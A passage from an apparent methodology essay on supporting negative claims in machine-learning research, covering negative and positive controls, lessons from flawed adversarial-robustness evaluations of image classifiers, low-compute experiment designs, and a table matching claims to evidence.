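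Negative controls are cases that lack what the search is looking for. If the search finds nothing in any of 20 such cases, its false-alarm rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. Untrained language models have been used as negative controls for alignment maps, and the most flexible maps wrongly found alignments in them.

Another of Tan's experiments shows how much a negative control can change a result. The team trained adapters on 2,000 addition problems and measured how much better they predicted those answers than the answers to 2,000 new problems. After reinforcement learning, the difference was 113 bits. It was also 55 bits for control adapters trained on problems from neither set, so only about half of the apparent memorisation was specific to the training examples. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was 215 bits and the control's was 22, so about 90% was specific to the training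 examples.

If there is an independent ceiling, such as a counting bound, the paper should report it next to the search result to show how much remains unknown. In the single-vector experiment, the result was about 7% of the ceiling.

### Failed attacks on image classifiers

Research on the security of image classifiers shows what can happen without strong controls. An adversarial example is an image changed very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attack searches for such changes, usually by gradient descent on the pixels, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, and many looked safe only because the attacks used to test them were weak.

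*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a negative goal, because to claim it is to claim that no attack will work. Random tests can't replace a good search, because a million of them have only a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

The share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack is an upper bound on its true robustness, since a better attack could lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to certain images can alter the answer. For the same classifier and test images,

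certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless. Some included steps with no usable gradient, others added randomness, and others had so many layers of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. For example, rounding each pixel makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no information about where adversarial examples are, although they still exist. The paper introduced new attacks that got around all three kinds of obstacle.

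Researchers then drew up lists of warning signs. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checks proposed by Carlini's team, which include adapting the attack to the defence, trying several kinds of attack, testing different limits on the size of the change, and comparing the result with brute-force search. An attack that fails even with no limit on the change must be broken, because a working one could replace the whole image. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes another warning sign, which is that an attack with full access to the network fails where one that uses only its answers succeeds, even though full access should never be a disadvantage.

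Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise and concluded that five common warning signs do not catch every case of useless gradients.

A planted adversarial example gives a more direct test. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) replaced only the last layer of a classifier. For each test image, they trained the new layer to separate slightly changed copies from copies at the edge of the permitted range. The copies at the edge then counted as adversarial examples, so a strong enough attack had to succeed. Of 13 published defences, 11 had been evaluated with attacks that failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann's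 team broke the other two with stronger attacks.

Two details of their method would be useful in other experiments. First, they ran a random search with about as many attempts as the attack, because a planted case that random guessing can find is too easy. Second, some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack that ignores the detector might still pass the test. They therefore added a reversed version, in which the attack had to find images that the detector rejects.

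Reporting every case matters too, because it is easy to pick out a few successes afterwards. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives results for every defence its team initially selected and describes the steps in the order they took them.

According to Zimmermann's team, adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, was the only uncertified defence that had survived repeated attacks by 2022. Certified defences had not reached the same level of robustness, but their level is proven, while the level for adversarial training could still fall if someone finds a better attack.

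### What a small team can afford

A full set of these measurements takes a lot of compute. Testing two systems at five budgets, with seven learning rates and five seeds, requires 350 runs before any controls. Small teams could reasonably object that only large companies can meet this standard.

Much of this cost applies only to comparisons and negative claims, since a team can publish a working solution without a budget curve.

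A minimal experiment for each system could start with three learning rates, each tested at a third of the full budget, and more if the best is at the edge of the range. The first three tests together use as much compute as one full run. Using the best rate, the team then does one full run with extra decays at a half and a quarter of the budget, which takes the compute of 1.15 full runs. Two more seeds at a third of the budget add 0.67, so the total is less than three full runs. This is enough to report what the method achieved and whether it was still improving, but not to rank two methods with similar scores.

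Running many controls is practical when each search is short. At 20 minutes per search, 20 positive controls take less than seven hours. If each search takes days, a team may manage only three controls, and three successes out of three only show that the power is above 0.37. In that case, the team should report the failed search as weak evidence.

Researchers already have some of the most useful information to report, such as how many settings they tried, over what range, and how many runs failed. For *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the range. None included everything on the team's checklist.

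### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Evidence | What a paper can say |
|---|---|
| A working solution, checked on fresh data if scores are noisy | "This is possible", or "the capacity is at least X" |
| The best score at one budget | "Our search reached X with this budget" |
| Complete runs at several budgets, with little change at the end | "More of the same training made little difference up to this budget" |
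| Two systems, each with its own sweep and several seeds | "A did better than B at this budget" |
| A failed search without positive controls | "We did not find it" |
| A failed search that found 20 of 20 planted cases | "We would probably have found a case like those we planted" |
| A proof or an exhaustive check | "No setting can do better than X" |
| A found solution and a proven ceiling | "The true value lies between X and Y" |

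The single-vector experiment shows how much the wording can matter. An overstated version of its result would be:

"One input vector for Llama-3.1-8B can hold at most 1,568 tokens of text."

The evidence supports this instead:

"Using one learning rate and at most 5,000 steps per text, we found single vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B predicted more than 99% of the tokens in 1,568-token texts, given the correct earlier tokens. We did not reach 99% at 2,048 tokens, the next length we tested, but a better search might."
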